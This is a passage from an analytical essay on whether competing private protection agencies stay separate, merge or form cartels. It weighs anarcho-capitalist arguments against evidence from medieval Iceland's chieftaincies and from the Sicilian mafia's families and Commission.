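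Both sides cite examples from ordinary business. Caplan points out that Visa and Mastercard compete even though each is a network of banks. He admits that antitrust law may explain some of the competition among the banks within each network. Caplan and Stringham also cite the Suffolk Bank of Boston, which ran a system that other banks joined. Members complained that it was high-handed, and many left when a rival opened in 1858. Cowen and Sutter cite American college sport. Colleges set up a national association in the early 1900s to limit violence in football, and it later limited what they could give players. In 1952 it approved penalties for colleges that exceeded the limits, and a rival association failed to end its control. All these organizations operated under a state, so Boston's bankers, for example, could leave the Suffolk without fearing that it would use force against them.

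Caplan expects protection agencies to form a weak network, meaning that each could operate without it. Most crime is local, so 20 agencies in Los Angeles would have many disputes with one another but few with agencies in Boston. The Los Angeles agencies could handle their disputes through 190 agreements between pairs, without a central court. Agencies would also earn money from patrols and guards, which don't require rivals' cooperation. This is a fairly good argument against a national cartel, but 20 agencies in one city might still collude.

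In *Law as a Regulated Private Good* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson agreed with Friedman that outlaws would probably lose customers even without much coordination against them, and with Caplan that there is room for optimism about weak networks. He still thought collusion was a serious concern and proposed private law under antitrust regulation. But whoever enforced those rules against armed agencies would presumably have to be stronger than the agencies.

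### An agency strong enough to ignore the court

Cowen and Sutter describe a dispute between two agencies, Able and Baker, as a game in which each can press its client's case or back down. Each agency does best if it presses and the other backs down, and worst if both press, because then they fight. If Baker is sure that Able will press, Baker does best to back down, and vice versa. Peace can therefore mean that the same agency always gives way, whoever is in the right. A court can improve on this by deciding each case on the evidence, but if Able presses regardless of the verdict, Baker still does best to back down.

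A court might order a client of a large agency to pay $1,000 to a client of a small one, and the large agency might refuse. If a fight would cost the small agency $3,000, it will drop the claim. Friedman's argument that an agency which settles its disputes on the battlefield will lose its customers doesn't apply here, because the agencies never fight. The large agency's client is $1,000 better off, so the small agency's clients, not the large one's, have a reason to switch. Their freedom to leave then speeds up consolidation, as in the first of Nozick's three outcomes.

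Friedman replies in *Anarchy and Efficient Law* that agencies would rarely threaten to leave an arbitration agreement, and would seldom succeed if they did. Other agencies would insist on the existing terms, since constant renegotiation is costly and may end in violence. He compares these terms to national borders, which do not shift by half a mile whenever one country becomes a little richer. He concedes that the original terms would reflect what each side could threaten. He writes that if such a system had begun in the American South in the 1840s, slaves might have bargained their way to freedom, but presumably on very unfavourable terms.

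Inertia of this kind may well protect small agencies against modest changes in strength. The argument is less convincing when one agency is stronger than all the others combined. If one of 10,000 equal agencies defies a court, the other 9,999 could unite against it, but an agency with 60% of the total force can defy two others with 20% each, even if they unite. Even a weaker agency that defies the courts may survive if each of the others leaves the fighting to someone else. Caplan is right that refusing to deal with a violent firm is in everyone's own interest, but attacking one is dangerous, and agencies that stay out of the fight still benefit.

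A foreign army raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *My Response to David Osterfeld*, Friedman calls defence against an aggressive state the hardest problem for a stateless society. He suggests that volunteers might make an invasion unprofitable even if they could not prevent it, and mentions the Estonian Defence League, which has 16,000 volunteers in a country of 1.3 million. He acknowledges that Estonia has a government, which presumably supplies their weapons. He also argues that a stateless society that works badly does not prove that states are better, since some states work badly too, and that the fair comparison is between otherwise similar societies with and without states.

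### Four questions that divide the two views

- **Does exit restrain protectors?** Friedman expects customers to leave an aggressive protector, while Nozick expects them to leave a weak one. Iceland's farmers had a legal right to change chieftains, so we can ask which kind of chieftain they left.
- **Do rivals merge or form cartels?** Lane and Tilly expect the strongest to remove the rest, and Cowen expects separate agencies to collude first. The Sicilian mafia families had every opportunity to do either.
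- **Does size lower the price?** Here the price includes the cost of disputes and of being robbed as well as the fee. If a large protector is cheaper on that measure, customers have a reason to gather under it without any conquest, as some traders in Somalia may have done.
- **Can customers organise?** Friedman's last safeguard is a population that has weapons and is willing to use them, while Konrad and Skaperdas are pessimistic about villages that try to defend themselves. Merchant guilds had another weapon, since their members could stop trading with a ruler who robbed them.

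## Does the right to change protectors keep them separate? Medieval Iceland

An Icelandic farmer could change his protector without moving house, and Friedman's argument depends on this freedom. Even so, the number of independent chieftains fell from several dozen to about seven, and in 1262–64 the king of Norway brought the remaining ones under his rule.

### Chieftaincies as property

Norse settlers reached Iceland around 870 and founded a national assembly, the Althing, around 930. The country had no king, army or police. A farmer got protection from a chieftain (*goði*), whose office was private property. In *Viking Age Iceland* (2021), the historian Jesse Byock explains that a man could inherit a chieftaincy, buy one, or receive one as a gift. Several men could also share one, and each could call himself a chieftain, so there were perhaps more than twice as many chieftains as chieftaincies.

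Kerekes and Williamson, in *Discovering Law*, count 36 chieftaincies around 930. Around 965 the Icelanders divided the island into four quarters and added three chieftaincies in the north, which made 39. They also created nine lesser ones, so that each quarter had the same weight in the law council. After that, a man could become a chieftain only by acquiring an existing chieftaincy or a share in one.

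Every farmer had to have a chieftain. He could choose any chieftain in his quarter of the country who would accept him, and either could end the arrangement by saying so before witnesses at a set time of year. Followers of rival chieftains lived side by side. A chieftain needed followers to serve as judges and support him in quarrels. Gogłoza (2018), in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*, points to sagas in which chieftains who lost too many followers had to give up or sell their chieftaincies. Each August the chieftains held local assemblies where, according to Byock, people noted which followers had deserted during the summer.

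These protectors were much smaller than the agencies Friedman imagined, which had 25,000 clients each. According to a twelfth-century chronicle, there were 4,560 farmers with full rights, or about 117 for each of the 39 chieftaincies. The total population was around 60,000, or about 1,500 people per chieftaincy.

### A killing, from charge to enforcement

Suppose a farmer called Ketill kills his neighbour Grímr in a quarrel over a field. No official will charge him, so Grímr's brother Oddr has to bring the case. If everyone involved belongs to the same district, Oddr can take it to the spring assembly, where each of three local chieftains appoints 12 farmers as judges. If Ketill belongs to another district, the case goes to one of four Quarter Courts at the Althing in June. At least 31 of the 36 judges have to agree, so six who side with Ketill can block a verdict. From about 1005, a Fifth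 Court decided deadlocked cases by simple majority.

If Oddr won, the court could order Ketill to pay compensation or declare him an outlaw. A lesser outlaw had to leave Iceland for three years. Anyone could kill a full outlaw, and nobody was allowed to shelter him or help him leave the country. Both kinds of outlaw lost their property. But the court had no officers to send after Ketill. The historian Jón Viðar Sigurðsson, in *The Role of Arbitration in the Settlement of Disputes in Iceland*, stresses that the winner had to carry out the judgment himself and stop the loser's friends from helping him. If Ketill's chieftain was as strong as Oddr's, Oddr might be unable to enforce the judgment.

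If Oddr was too weak to enforce his claim, he could sell it. Suppose Grímr's death is worth 20 cows in compensation, and Oddr has one chance in ten of making Ketill pay, while a strong chieftain has eight in ten. The claim is then worth 2 cows to Oddr and 16 to the chieftain, and both gain if Oddr sells it for 9. The sale also raises the average amount Ketill can expect to pay from 2 cows to 16. Kerekes and Williamson, like Friedman, think such sales discouraged powerful people from abusing poor ones. However, the seller needs several possible buyers. A lord who controls the whole district can offer Oddr barely more than 2 cows, and if Ketill is one of that lord's own men, Oddr may find no buyer at all.

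In practice, most such cases never reached a verdict. Sigurðsson finds that chieftains used the courts mainly to put pressure on opponents, and that arbitration settled almost all major disputes. Friends of both sides arranged a truce, the parties shook hands on accepting a decision, and the arbitrators usually set a sum in compensation. The arbitrators could not outlaw anyone or take away his land or chieftaincy unless the parties had agreed to it beforehand. Chieftains served as arbitrators in about three quarters of the cases Sigurðsson studied.

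An arbitrator had to be at least as powerful or influential as the people he judged. Around 1180, the wife of the chieftain Páll Sölvason tried to gouge out the eye of another chieftain, Hvamm-Sturla, and wounded him in the face. Sturla won the right to set the compensation himself and asked for the equivalent of 240 cows. Páll refused and turned to Jón Loftsson, the most powerful chieftain in Iceland, who forced Sturla to lower his demand to 30. To placate Sturla, Jón gave him gifts and fostered his son Snorri.

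Sturla had earlier spent about fourteen years in conflict with the chieftain Einarr Þorgilsson. The courts sentenced both men to three years' exile, and each responded by confiscating the other's property. Einarr then looted and burned Sturla's farm on his way to the Althing. They made a lasting peace only in 1172, after Sturla had beaten Einarr in battle and the two most powerful chieftains in the country had arbitrated.

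The Icelanders had common laws and courts, but a farmer still needed a strong chieftain because the courts left enforcement to the parties. Sigurðsson writes that a chieftain had to support a follower whether or not the follower was in the right, and that farmers could leave a chieftain they thought would not help them. A chieftain who won cases attracted more followers, which made him stronger in the next case. This is much closer to Nozick's prediction, that people leave weak protectors, than to Friedman's.

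### From dozens of chieftains to about seven

The change from personal followings to territorial rule began in the north. Sverrir Jakobsson (2016), in *From Charismatic Power to State Power*, recounts that Kolbeinn Tumason became lord of the whole district of Skagafjörðr a few years before 1190. In 1190 Guðmundr Þorvaldsson gained control of two chieftaincies in neighbouring Eyjafjörðr and abolished the spring assembly there. He said he wanted to avoid fighting at the assembly, and presented himself as a better guarantor of peace than the courts. From then on, one man held both chieftaincies and ruled the district.

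In the south, Jón Loftsson's three sons all became chieftains in the 1190s, mostly through alliances with other important families. In the west, Hvamm-Sturla had been one chieftain among many, but his sons, known as the Sturlungs, built a regional lordship in less than ten years. The eldest got his chieftaincy through his mother's relationship with another chieftain. In 1190, the archbishop in Norway banned priests from being chieftains. This unintentionally helped the Sturlungs, because men from two rival families then chose careers in the Church.

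| Date | Protectors |
|---|---|
| About 930 | 36 chieftaincies, some with several chieftains |
| About 965 | 39 chieftaincies, plus nine lesser ones |
| 1190s | Single lords or families take over whole districts |
| After 1220 | About seven chieftains |
| 1246 | One lord in the north, with one main rival in the south |
| 1262–64 | The king of Norway |

By 1220 a few families controlled most of the country. With seven chieftains, the average following would have been about 650 farmers, more than five times the earlier figure. In Jakobsson's narrative, most of this growth came from marriages, alliances and transfers of chieftaincies. The major battles came later, and he describes no general movement of farmers from small chieftains to large ones.

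This order of events does not fit either version of the argument for a dominant protector very well. Chieftains mostly combined their holdings by agreement, which was easy because a chieftaincy was property that its owner could hand over. Customers did not gather under the largest protector by choice, and the strongest did not first have to defeat the others. A farmer could leave his chieftain but could not stop him from selling out to a neighbour. The farmer could only look for another chieftain afterwards, when there were fewer to choose from.

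The new lords did not form a lasting cartel either. Jakobsson suggests that the handful of families who had gained so much went on to destroy one another because their position was insecure. A lord often ruled on behalf of other chieftains who still legally owned their chieftaincies, and neither law nor tradition backed his control. The Sturlungs became one another's main rivals just as their power peaked.

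The wars were worst from 1235. In 1238 Gizur Þorvaldsson and Kolbeinn Arnórsson defeated the strongest Sturlungs, Sighvatr Sturluson and his son Sturla, who both died in the battle. In 1241 Gizur's men killed Snorri Sturluson, whom Jón Loftsson had fostered as a boy sixty years before. Snorri's nephew Þórðr fought Kolbeinn at sea in 1244, and in 1246 he beat Kolbeinn's successor and became sole ruler of the north. Þórðr and Gizur, his main remaining rival, then sailed to Norway to ask King Hákon to settle their differences.

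Hákon sent Þórðr back in 1247 to bring Iceland under the crown, recalled him in 1250, and divided the task among three other Icelanders. Two of them were dead by 1258, and the third, Gizur, had left Iceland in 1254. Hákon then made Gizur an earl and sent him back. In 1261 the king increased the pressure by giving Gizur's rival Hrafn Oddsson a district to rule. The north, the west and part of the south accepted the king in 1262, the rest of the south in 1263 and the east in 1264.

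### What drove the concentration

Most libertarian accounts blame the tithe, a compulsory church tax that the Althing adopted in 1096 or 1097. Kerekes and Williamson, following Long (1994) in *The Decline and Fall of Private Law in Iceland*, argue that the tithe undermined institutions that had been working well. According to Mises Daily, Long points out that the share for a church's upkeep went to the landowner, usually a chieftain. A chieftain with this income had less to fear from losing followers. Suppose he has 100 followers who each bring him the value of one sheep a year. If 30 leave, he loses 30% of his income, but if his church also brings him the value of 100 sheep a year, he loses only 15%.

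According to Mises Daily, chieftains did not have to pay the tithe. Gogłoza instead describes it as a tax on every adult with more than a minimum of property, with a lower rate for richer people. On either account, it favoured the wealthy. Gogłoza later offered an interest-group explanation for the tithe in *Islandzka dziesięcina w świetle teorii grup interesu* (2019). Medieval writers had attributed it to the Icelanders' respect for their bishop.

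The main weakness of this explanation is the delay of more than ninety years between the tithe and the district lordships of the 1190s. Church income could have built up slowly, and several leading families had close ties to the Church. In 1143 almost half of the chieftains were also priests, and Kolbeinn Tumason tried to put the northern bishopric under his family's control. But the Sturlungs benefited when their rivals chose the Church over their chieftaincies. The case for the tithe would be stronger if the districts with the richest churches had consolidated first.

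The economist Birgir Þór Runólfsson, who has also published as Birgir Solvason, connects the Church to farmers' loss of the ability to change chieftains. Solvason (1993), in *Institutional evolution in the Icelandic Commonwealth*, attributes the Commonwealth's decline to rent-seeking, the use of power to capture income instead of producing anything. According to Runólfsson (1991), in *Ordered Anarchy, State and Rent-Seeking*, chieftains sold legal and religious services together, which made each a local monopolist, in effect a tiny state. These states then fought over land, people and churches until few remained. The reasoning is plausible because a church served a fixed area, so a farmer who changed chieftains might now have to give up his local church as well.

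Leaving also became harder for simpler reasons. When Guðmundr abolished the spring assembly in Eyjafjörðr, farmers there lost a meeting where they could have compared chieftains and found a new one. The law generally limited a farmer to chieftains in his own quarter, which had once given him a choice of nine or more. With only seven chieftains across the four quarters, he had fewer than two to choose from on average. The regional lords collected payments, including a sheep toll and a cheese toll, and a farmer who objected could hardly look for a lord nearby who charged less.

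Long also blamed the limit on the number of chieftaincies. A blog post titled *Iceland*, which summarises his argument, compares the limit to a fixed supply of taxi medallions. Cowen and Sutter expect established protectors to put up this kind of barrier against newcomers. The limit had existed for more than two centuries before the lordships appeared, so it can't have been enough to cause them, and sharing chieftaincies made it less strict. It probably mattered more later, when an ambitious farmer in a district with one lord could not found a chieftaincy of his own.

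As chieftains became more powerful, the courts could no longer control their feuds. In 1180 Jón Loftsson could make Hvamm-Sturla accept an eighth of what he had asked for. By the 1230s the feuding lords were the most powerful men in Iceland, and nobody there could force a settlement on them. In 1228 allies of Sturla Sighvatsson killed the chieftain Þorvaldr Snorrason. Þorvaldr's sons raided Sturla's farm while he was away, maiming and killing women and weaker men, and in 1232 Sturla killed the sons. Lords who wanted an arbitrator stronger than themselves had to go abroad. Concentration seems more likely to have ruined arbitration than to have resulted from its failure, since the lordships came first.

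The king of Norway's involvement therefore explains the end of the consolidation much better than the beginning. Hákon's strategy was to make the chieftains his retainers. Retainers had to let him settle their disputes with one another, and they gradually handed over their chieftaincies in return for his support. Sigurðsson dates the king's serious involvement to after 1220, when only about seven chieftains were left. The archbishop's ban on priest-chieftains was an earlier Norwegian influence, but the northern lordships were already forming when it came.

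Hákon had resources that no Icelander could match. *Slímusetur in Early Icelandic Law* (2023) notes that even the greatest Icelandic leaders could not compare with the foremost Norwegian nobles. Durrenberger (1988) adds that chieftains needed imported luxuries to keep up their position, and that the Icelanders demanded trading ships from Norway in return for their submission. He thinks a society with marked ranks and no state was bound to be unstable. Runólfsson calls the submission a voluntary choice by the farmers, but this needs qualification. In Jakobsson's account, the first farmers to submit, those of two northern districts in 1256, did so under pressure from one of the king's courtiers.

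A review in The New York Review of Books blames private government itself for civil war and the loss of independence. But if private protection collapses by its nature, we still have to explain why it lasted about 260 years before the first district lordships. The tithe, the loss of nearby alternatives and the trade in chieftaincies at least suggest why the change came when it did. The trade in chieftaincies has the most direct support of the three, because we can see chieftaincies passing to the men who became lords. It is much less certain whether those men would have gathered so many without church income.

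Events after the takeover suggest that the right to leave had benefited farmers. Sigurðsson describes how the leading families became royal officials who drew their power from the king and no longer needed farmers' support. The feasts and gifts that chieftains had used to court farmers gradually ended, and officials had to prosecute men they would once have defended. But the takeover also brought peace. Quarrels within the local elite continued, but on a far smaller scale than the wars between 1220 and 1260.

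### How violent was it?

Friedman's 1979 paper, *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law*, estimated that Icelanders killed one another during the civil wars at about the American murder rate of his own day, which was nearly 10 a year per 100,000 people. In a population of 60,000, that would mean about 6 killings a year, or 300 over fifty years.

Kerekes and Williamson repeated this estimate in 2012 as a comparison with the modern United States, but the American rate had dropped below 5 by then, so Iceland's would have been about twice as high. The population figure is also uncertain. If Iceland had 40,000 people instead of 60,000, the same 300 deaths would give a rate of 15.

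The number of deaths is even harder to check. The main sources for the wars are sagas about the quarrels of chieftains and their kin, which are less likely to mention a farmhand's death. Icelandic law even let people kill a vagrant without liability. If the sagas missed half the killings, the true rate was about 20 per 100,000. But American hospitals save many people whose wounds would have killed a medieval farmer, so equal death rates would mean fewer serious attacks in Iceland.

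These deaths come from the decades after the chieftaincies had passed to a few families. To judge whether divided protection kept the peace, we would need the rate for the two and a half centuries before that. Byock, whom Kerekes and Williamson quote, says that until the mid-thirteenth century Iceland had almost none of the pitched battles common elsewhere. If he is right, Iceland had fewer pitched battles with dozens of chieftains than with seven, but it may still have had many small killings, since the family sagas are full of them.

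Geloso and Leeson, in *Are Anarcho-Capitalists Insane?*, compare living standards instead. They find that Icelanders were probably taller than people in England, Norway and Scotland but shorter than Swedes, and conclude that Europeans who lived under governments do not seem to have been better off. However, their Icelandic sample for the twelfth to sixteenth centuries has only six skeletons, and most of that period came after the king took over. *Is Medieval Iceland an example of "anarcho"-capitalism working in practice?* quotes William Ian Miller, a legal historian of Iceland, who thought that Icelanders shared hardship more evenly before they had to maintain a state. Neither claim is much evidence of how safe people were.

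### How much choice did farmers have?

Gogłoza argues that modern anarchists present the privileges of a minority as the freedom of a whole society. Only the head of a farm could choose a chieftain, and a tenant had to own a dairy herd to qualify. Everyone else in the household belonged to the same chieftain's following. Labourers had to join a farm for a year at a time. Slaves and debt bondsmen had no say.

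A tenant who rented his farm, and perhaps his animals, from a chieftain could also lose his living if he followed someone else. The archaeologist and historian Orri Vésteinsson thinks that about 2,500 farms were leased in the twelfth century and that their tenants were free only in a technical sense. Sigurðsson puts tenants at no more than a quarter of farmers even in the thirteenth century and considers them fairly independent. If all of Vésteinsson's tenants were among the 4,560 farmers with full rights, about 2,060 of those farmers owned their land. On Sigurðsson's figure, the number would be at least 3,420.

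Even on the lower figure, each chieftaincy had an average of more than 50 landowning farmers, enough to hurt a chieftain if many of them left. But their freedom to leave did not necessarily help their poorer neighbours. A chieftain could give the best gifts and the most help to the farmers he feared losing and neglect his tenants, whereas a shop with one price has to keep it low for everyone if half its customers are ready to leave. Gogłoza cites estimates that wealthier farmers made up about a tenth of the total, and thinks their support mattered more to chieftains than the loyalty of ordinary people.

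Farmers could still make trouble for a lord late in the wars. In the early 1250s, those in Borgarfjörðr were unwilling to follow Þorgils Böðvarsson, whom the king had sent to lead them. In 1255, farmers in Skagafjörðr opposed a lord who had taken their bishop captive, and he had to let the bishop go. When Þorvarðr Þórarinsson killed Þorgils in 1258, he became so unpopular in Eyjafjörðr that he soon had to leave the district. These cases illustrate the restraint that Friedman expects customers to exert on aggressive protectors, but in each of them farmers acted together against one lord rather than moving one by one to a competitor.

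The law books show that a farmer had the right to leave but not how often anyone used it. They are thirteenth-century collections, so they may describe the early period inaccurately. The sagas show people using the law, but the ones about 930 to 1030 were written long afterwards. Sigurðsson criticises Miller for relying almost entirely on these family sagas, and both Miller and Byock for not always following disputes from start to finish. Palsson (2001), reviewing Sigurðsson's book on the chieftains, found his view of the literature somewhat vague at times. Gogłoza notes that saga writers were interested mainly in the larger farmers, who had the widest choices.

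Archaeology offers an independent check on the written sources. Excavators have found a few large early farms with good access to resources, and many small farms of nearly equal size in regular rows. Gogłoza reports that the small farms almost certainly could not have supported themselves, which suggests that some farmers depended on landlords from the beginning, although ruins cannot show whom a farmer followed.

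The best evidence would be two lists of the same chieftain's followers, made some years apart, that recorded who owned each farm. If tenants almost always followed their landlord's chieftain while owners moved about, only a minority had a real choice. If hardly anyone moved, the right was mostly nominal. Without such lists, historians could collect every case of a farmer changing chieftains in the sagas about the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, and record whether the farmer owned his land and whether the old chieftain had just lost a case or mistreated someone. This collection would be biased towards prominent farmers, but it could show whether people left weak chieftains or brutal ones.

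## Do rival protectors merge or form a cartel? The Sicilian mafia

Icelandic chieftains could combine their followings by buying, inheriting or giving away chieftaincies. Sicily's mafia families, by contrast, have mostly stayed separate for well over a century, each with its own village or city district. From 1957 they also had a joint body, the Commission, which at times controlled who could do business where. Sicily came closest to having a single protector in the early 1980s, when a faction from the town of Corleone seized the Commission by killing the leaders who stood in its way.

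### Guards without lords

At the start of the nineteenth century, barons had feudal lordship over about three quarters of Sicily's villages. Each baron kept a private army to guard the fields and police the peasants. Sicily abolished feudalism in 1812, and later laws ended the eldest son's right to the whole estate and let creditors seize land. The historian Denis Mack Smith estimates that the number of large landowners rose from 2,000 in 1812 to 20,000 in 1860. The barons' guards could now work for any of these landowners.

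*Land Reform, the Market for Protection and the Origins of the Sicilian Mafia* (Bandiera 2002) explains why the new owners needed guards. Owners preferred to live in the cities, and labourers lived in the towns where farmers hired them by the day, so hardly anyone was in the countryside at night to stop cattle thieves. Before Italian unification, the island usually had fewer than 350 policemen. Many were former bandits whom the government had recruited because they knew the local criminals, and they often made deals with those criminals.

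Franchetti, whose 1876 account is still a main source on the early mafia, thought that the end of feudalism had allowed anyone with money to hire the barons' former thugs, though employers now had to treat them as equals. He called the trade an "industry of violence". According to Gambetta, Franchetti thought that clever and ambitious Sicilians had no other way to rise, and that those who succeeded had the qualities of a good businessman, such as foresight and caution. Franchetti also believed that the upper classes could have destroyed this industry but found it too useful.

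A reputation for violence made protection less work. An estate manager told the anthropologist Anton Blok that the robberies stopped once the estate hired a mafioso as a guard, although the man rarely came to inspect it. A protector with that reputation can cover many farms this way, whereas an unknown newcomer has to patrol them or fight.

A protector also has reasons to turn customers away. Gambetta gives three reasons why the camorra man at the Naples horse market would rather vouch for a few sellers than for all of them. If the whole market had a good name, sellers could benefit from it without paying him. He could not watch every sale, and a bad horse sold under his guarantee would damage his reputation. Buyers might also come to trust the sellers themselves and stop needing him. His customers therefore pay for an advantage over people who lack his protection, and he loses some of his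 value to them if a rival sells the same advantage nearby. Franchetti thought that only another group just as strong could limit a group's expansion.

By the 1870s most villages had one such group, and larger towns had two or more that shared the territory. The groups sometimes helped one another recover stolen goods and sometimes fought over borders. A parliamentary report of 1876 found that the mafia had no statutes, meetings or leaders, so Sicily at first had many local monopolies but no cartel.

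### Divided land, lemons and sulphur

Bandiera argues that a protector earns more where many people own the land, because the owners bid against one another. In an invented example, a village harvests 100 sacks of grain, and a protector can save 80 of them from thieves at no cost to himself. Two owners harvest 50 sacks each. If the protector guards both, each keeps 40. If he guards only one, that owner keeps all 50 and the thieves take everything from the other. Each owner would pay 10 sacks to have the other left out, so each must pay 10 to be included.

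| Owners | Harvest of each | Saved from thieves, each | Each pays | Protector receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 60 |
| 5 | 20 | 16 | 16 | 80 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 80 |

In this model, a single owner pays nothing because the protector has nobody else to sell to, while five or more owners pay him the full value of the losses he prevents. Real prices were surely less extreme, but the example shows how dividing an estate can enrich its guards even if the harvest stays the same.

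To test this, Bandiera used a parliamentary inquiry that began in 1881 and covered 70 towns in western Sicily. She scored each town from 0 to 3 according to how the local prosecutor described the mafia, with a 3 for a town where it "rules as a king". The mafia scored 2 or 3 in 28 of the 55 towns where small or medium holdings prevailed, but in only 3 of the 15 towns with large estates. Towns with divided land scored 0.71 higher on average, though the data are consistent with a difference of anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.2. Land division alone explained only 6% of the variation between towns, and 22 of the 55 towns with divided land had no mafia. Bandiera had no figures for the number of bandits or for how often landowners were away, both of which probably mattered.

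*Origins of the Sicilian Mafia* (Dimico, Isopi and Olsson, 2017) instead links the mafia's origins to lemons and oranges. Foreign demand for them grew after the discovery that citrus fruit cured scurvy. Growers had to build walls and wait years for the trees to bear fruit, and frost ruled out much of the island, so those who could grow lemons made large profits. A thief could also quickly fill a bucket with lemons and sell them for a good price.

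In a 2012 version of the study, Dimico and colleagues used judges' answers to the same inquiry for 127 towns across Sicily. In 44 of them, the judge named the mafia as the most common form of crime. Citrus growing raised the probability of this answer by about 30 percentage points in one statistical model and 45 in another. Highly divided land had no clear effect and large plantations raised the probability, which fits poorly with Bandiera's argument. But government policies to divide the land also raised it in towns where officials thought the policies had worked. The measure is also crude, because a town with an active mafia but even more cattle theft would count as having no mafia. Bandiera's scores avoid this problem but cover only the west.

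Sulphur, another valuable export, seems to have had a similar effect. Buonanno, Durante and colleagues (2015), in *Poor Institutions, Rich Mines*, found more mafia in municipalities with more sulphur, for which foreign demand was rising steeply. Acemoglu, De Feo and De Luca (2020), in *Weak States*, studied a later, different use of mafia force. A severe drought in 1893 helped socialist peasant leagues to spread, and landowners, estate managers and local politicians turned to the mafia to fight them. Because nobody controls rainfall, the drought is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of crops.

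Lemon groves, mines and estates cannot be moved, so their owners could not switch to a cheaper protector in the next valley. A protector also had to be known locally to be useful. These constraints may explain why protection in Sicily started out so divided, but they do not explain why it stayed divided once there were railways, telephones and cars.

### Families, licences and the Commission

Leeson and Rogers, in *Organizing Crime*, count more than a hundred mafia families in Sicily. Members of a family are usually not relatives. A boss leads each family, with a deputy, one to three advisers, and captains who each supervise a few ordinary members. Most families have 10 to 30 members. The largest, in Catania, had 214 people at its height, but only 44 of them had been initiated as full members.

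Anyone who wants to sell protection in a boss's territory needs his permission, and a large family may hand out parts of its territory, or particular trades, to smaller groups. The mafioso Stefano Calzetta said that young men who set up on their own, "self-made men", don't live long. The boss's control also extends to his customers. A building firm that won a contract in another family's territory had to ask for permission through its own protector. In the late 1970s, gangsters in Messina demanded money from the Costanzo family, builders from Catania who had opened a site there. The builders complained to Catania's acting boss, and someone later killed one of the gangsters.

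From 1957 the families built a second level of organization above the individual family. Groups of about three neighbouring families formed a district, and one of their bosses represented it on a provincial commission. "The Commission" usually means Palermo's. It settled quarrels between families, chose a new boss when a family could not, and ruled on changes of territory. Killing someone required the consent of the boss in whose territory it would happen, and the Commission was supposed to enforce this rule. In 1975 most of the provinces also set up a commission for the whole island.

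Much of what we know about this system comes from a few members who turned informer in the 1980s, above all Tommaso Buscetta of Palermo and Antonino Calderone of Catania. Both had lost relatives to the Corleonesi, the faction from Corleone, so they had reason to describe an orderly society that their enemies had corrupted. They also knew little about other families. Buscetta said the mafia limited contact between families to keep its secrets. Calderone thought there might be 500 families, while other estimates range from 105 to 186. The two men also disagreed on whether the boss or the members chose a family's advisers.

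When police caught the Corleonesi leader Bernardo Provenzano in 2006, they found typed notes in which he settled disputes between bosses over territory and extortion money, so the informers are probably right that families had borders and that somebody arbitrated between them. Their accounts are weaker evidence of how often the bosses obeyed.

### A cartel that sets no prices

Economists expect cartels to be fragile, especially when no court will enforce the agreement. *From Wild West to the Godfather* suggests how one could last. In Anderson and Bandiera's model, the mafia limits only the number of protectors, so its members have no agreed price to undercut. The economists compare the mafia to McDonald's, which protects its brand and decides how many restaurants there should be. Cowen and Sutter similarly thought that protectors would find it easier to keep out newcomers than to fix prices.

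The danger then comes from outsiders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the protectors in a district take in the following sums each year.

| Active protectors | Total takings | Takings of each |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 16.7 |
| 7 | 104 | 14.9 |
| 12 | 120 | 10.0 |
| 13 | 121 | 9.3 |

A protector working alone has costs of 10, so without a coalition newcomers enter until there are 12 protectors and none makes a profit. Suppose the 12 form a coalition. Six of them stop working, and the other six share a reputation, which lowers the costs of each to 8. Together, the six active members have 52 left after costs. If they pay each retired member 4, they keep 28, and all 12 are better off.

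In the model, an outsider who became the seventh protector would make a profit of 4.9. But if the coalition sent its six spare men back to work, there would be 13 protectors, and the outsider would lose 0.7 a year. The members would still make 1.3 each because their costs are lower, so they could wait for him to give up. An outsider who expects this will not enter, so the spare men deter rivals without having to fight.

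Large mafia families let smaller ones work under their supervision, and four fifths of the people around the Catania family were not full members. The result also depends on the coalition having lower costs than outsiders. If an outsider could build a reputation as cheaply as a member, or if coordinating so many people were expensive, some outsiders would survive at the edges of the market.

The earlier example of 50 thieves and 50 unguarded owners, each with an even chance of keeping his goods, shows why the coalition would add extortion. If the goods are worth 100 and a guard raises the chance of keeping them to 90%, owners will pay up to 40 for a guard. If the coalition hires 25 more thieves to rob only unguarded owners, those owners' chance falls to 40% and a guard becomes worth 50. With 50 customers, the coalition can charge 500 more in total, so it profits if each extra thief costs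 less than 20. Anderson and Bandiera find that the coalition always profits from hiring at least some thieves. A lone protector would gain much less, presumably because thieves who frighten owners across the region mostly raise demand for other protectors.

Anderson and Bandiera expect such coalitions at middle levels of development. In a very poor region, many people steal because they have few other ways to make a living. Theft then supports so many protectors that organising them all into one coalition costs more than it earns. In a rich region, most potential thieves have better jobs, so few owners need a guard. A region in between has enough theft to support protectors, but few enough protectors to organise.

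Southern Italy fits the model fairly well. According to Gambetta, organised crime developed in areas with thriving small farms, but not where people farmed mainly to feed themselves. However, the mafia has survived even though Sicily is now far richer than in 1880. In the model, this can happen because rich owners may prefer the mafia to a government concerned for everyone's welfare. Such a government would protect valuable property less heavily than a mafia would, because guards drive thieves towards poorer neighbours. This could explain why some shopkeepers and builders have dealt with the mafia willingly, but it does not fit the many who paid out of fear.

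More seriously, the model leaves out war between members. In it, coalitions form peacefully and no member tries to take another's territory. Yet the families have fought two large wars since they created the Commission.

### Does a cartel need a boss?

Leeson and Rogers think that a criminal cartel needs someone to enforce it. They argue that selling protection in a Sicilian town takes only a gun, or sometimes just strong fists, so without a mafia there could be hundreds of sellers. This gives existing protectors a strong reason to keep others out. Criminals can punish cheats with violence, which works better than a fine but cannot be undone after a mistake. If everyone in a cartel may kill suspected cheats, a single mistake can start a war among all of them, so the members leave punishment to a boss. If two territories have 100 protectors each, two bosses can also negotiate a border more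 easily than 200 men could.

Caribbean pirates are the contrasting case. A pirate needed a ship, cannon and a crew that averaged about 80 men, so even 2,400 pirates made only about 30 crews. With so few competitors, crews had little to gain from a cartel. They elected their captains, who had special authority only in battle, and nobody needed permission to become a pirate. Other differences could explain the contrast, however. For example, pirates robbed moving ships on the open sea, where they could hardly have enforced borders.

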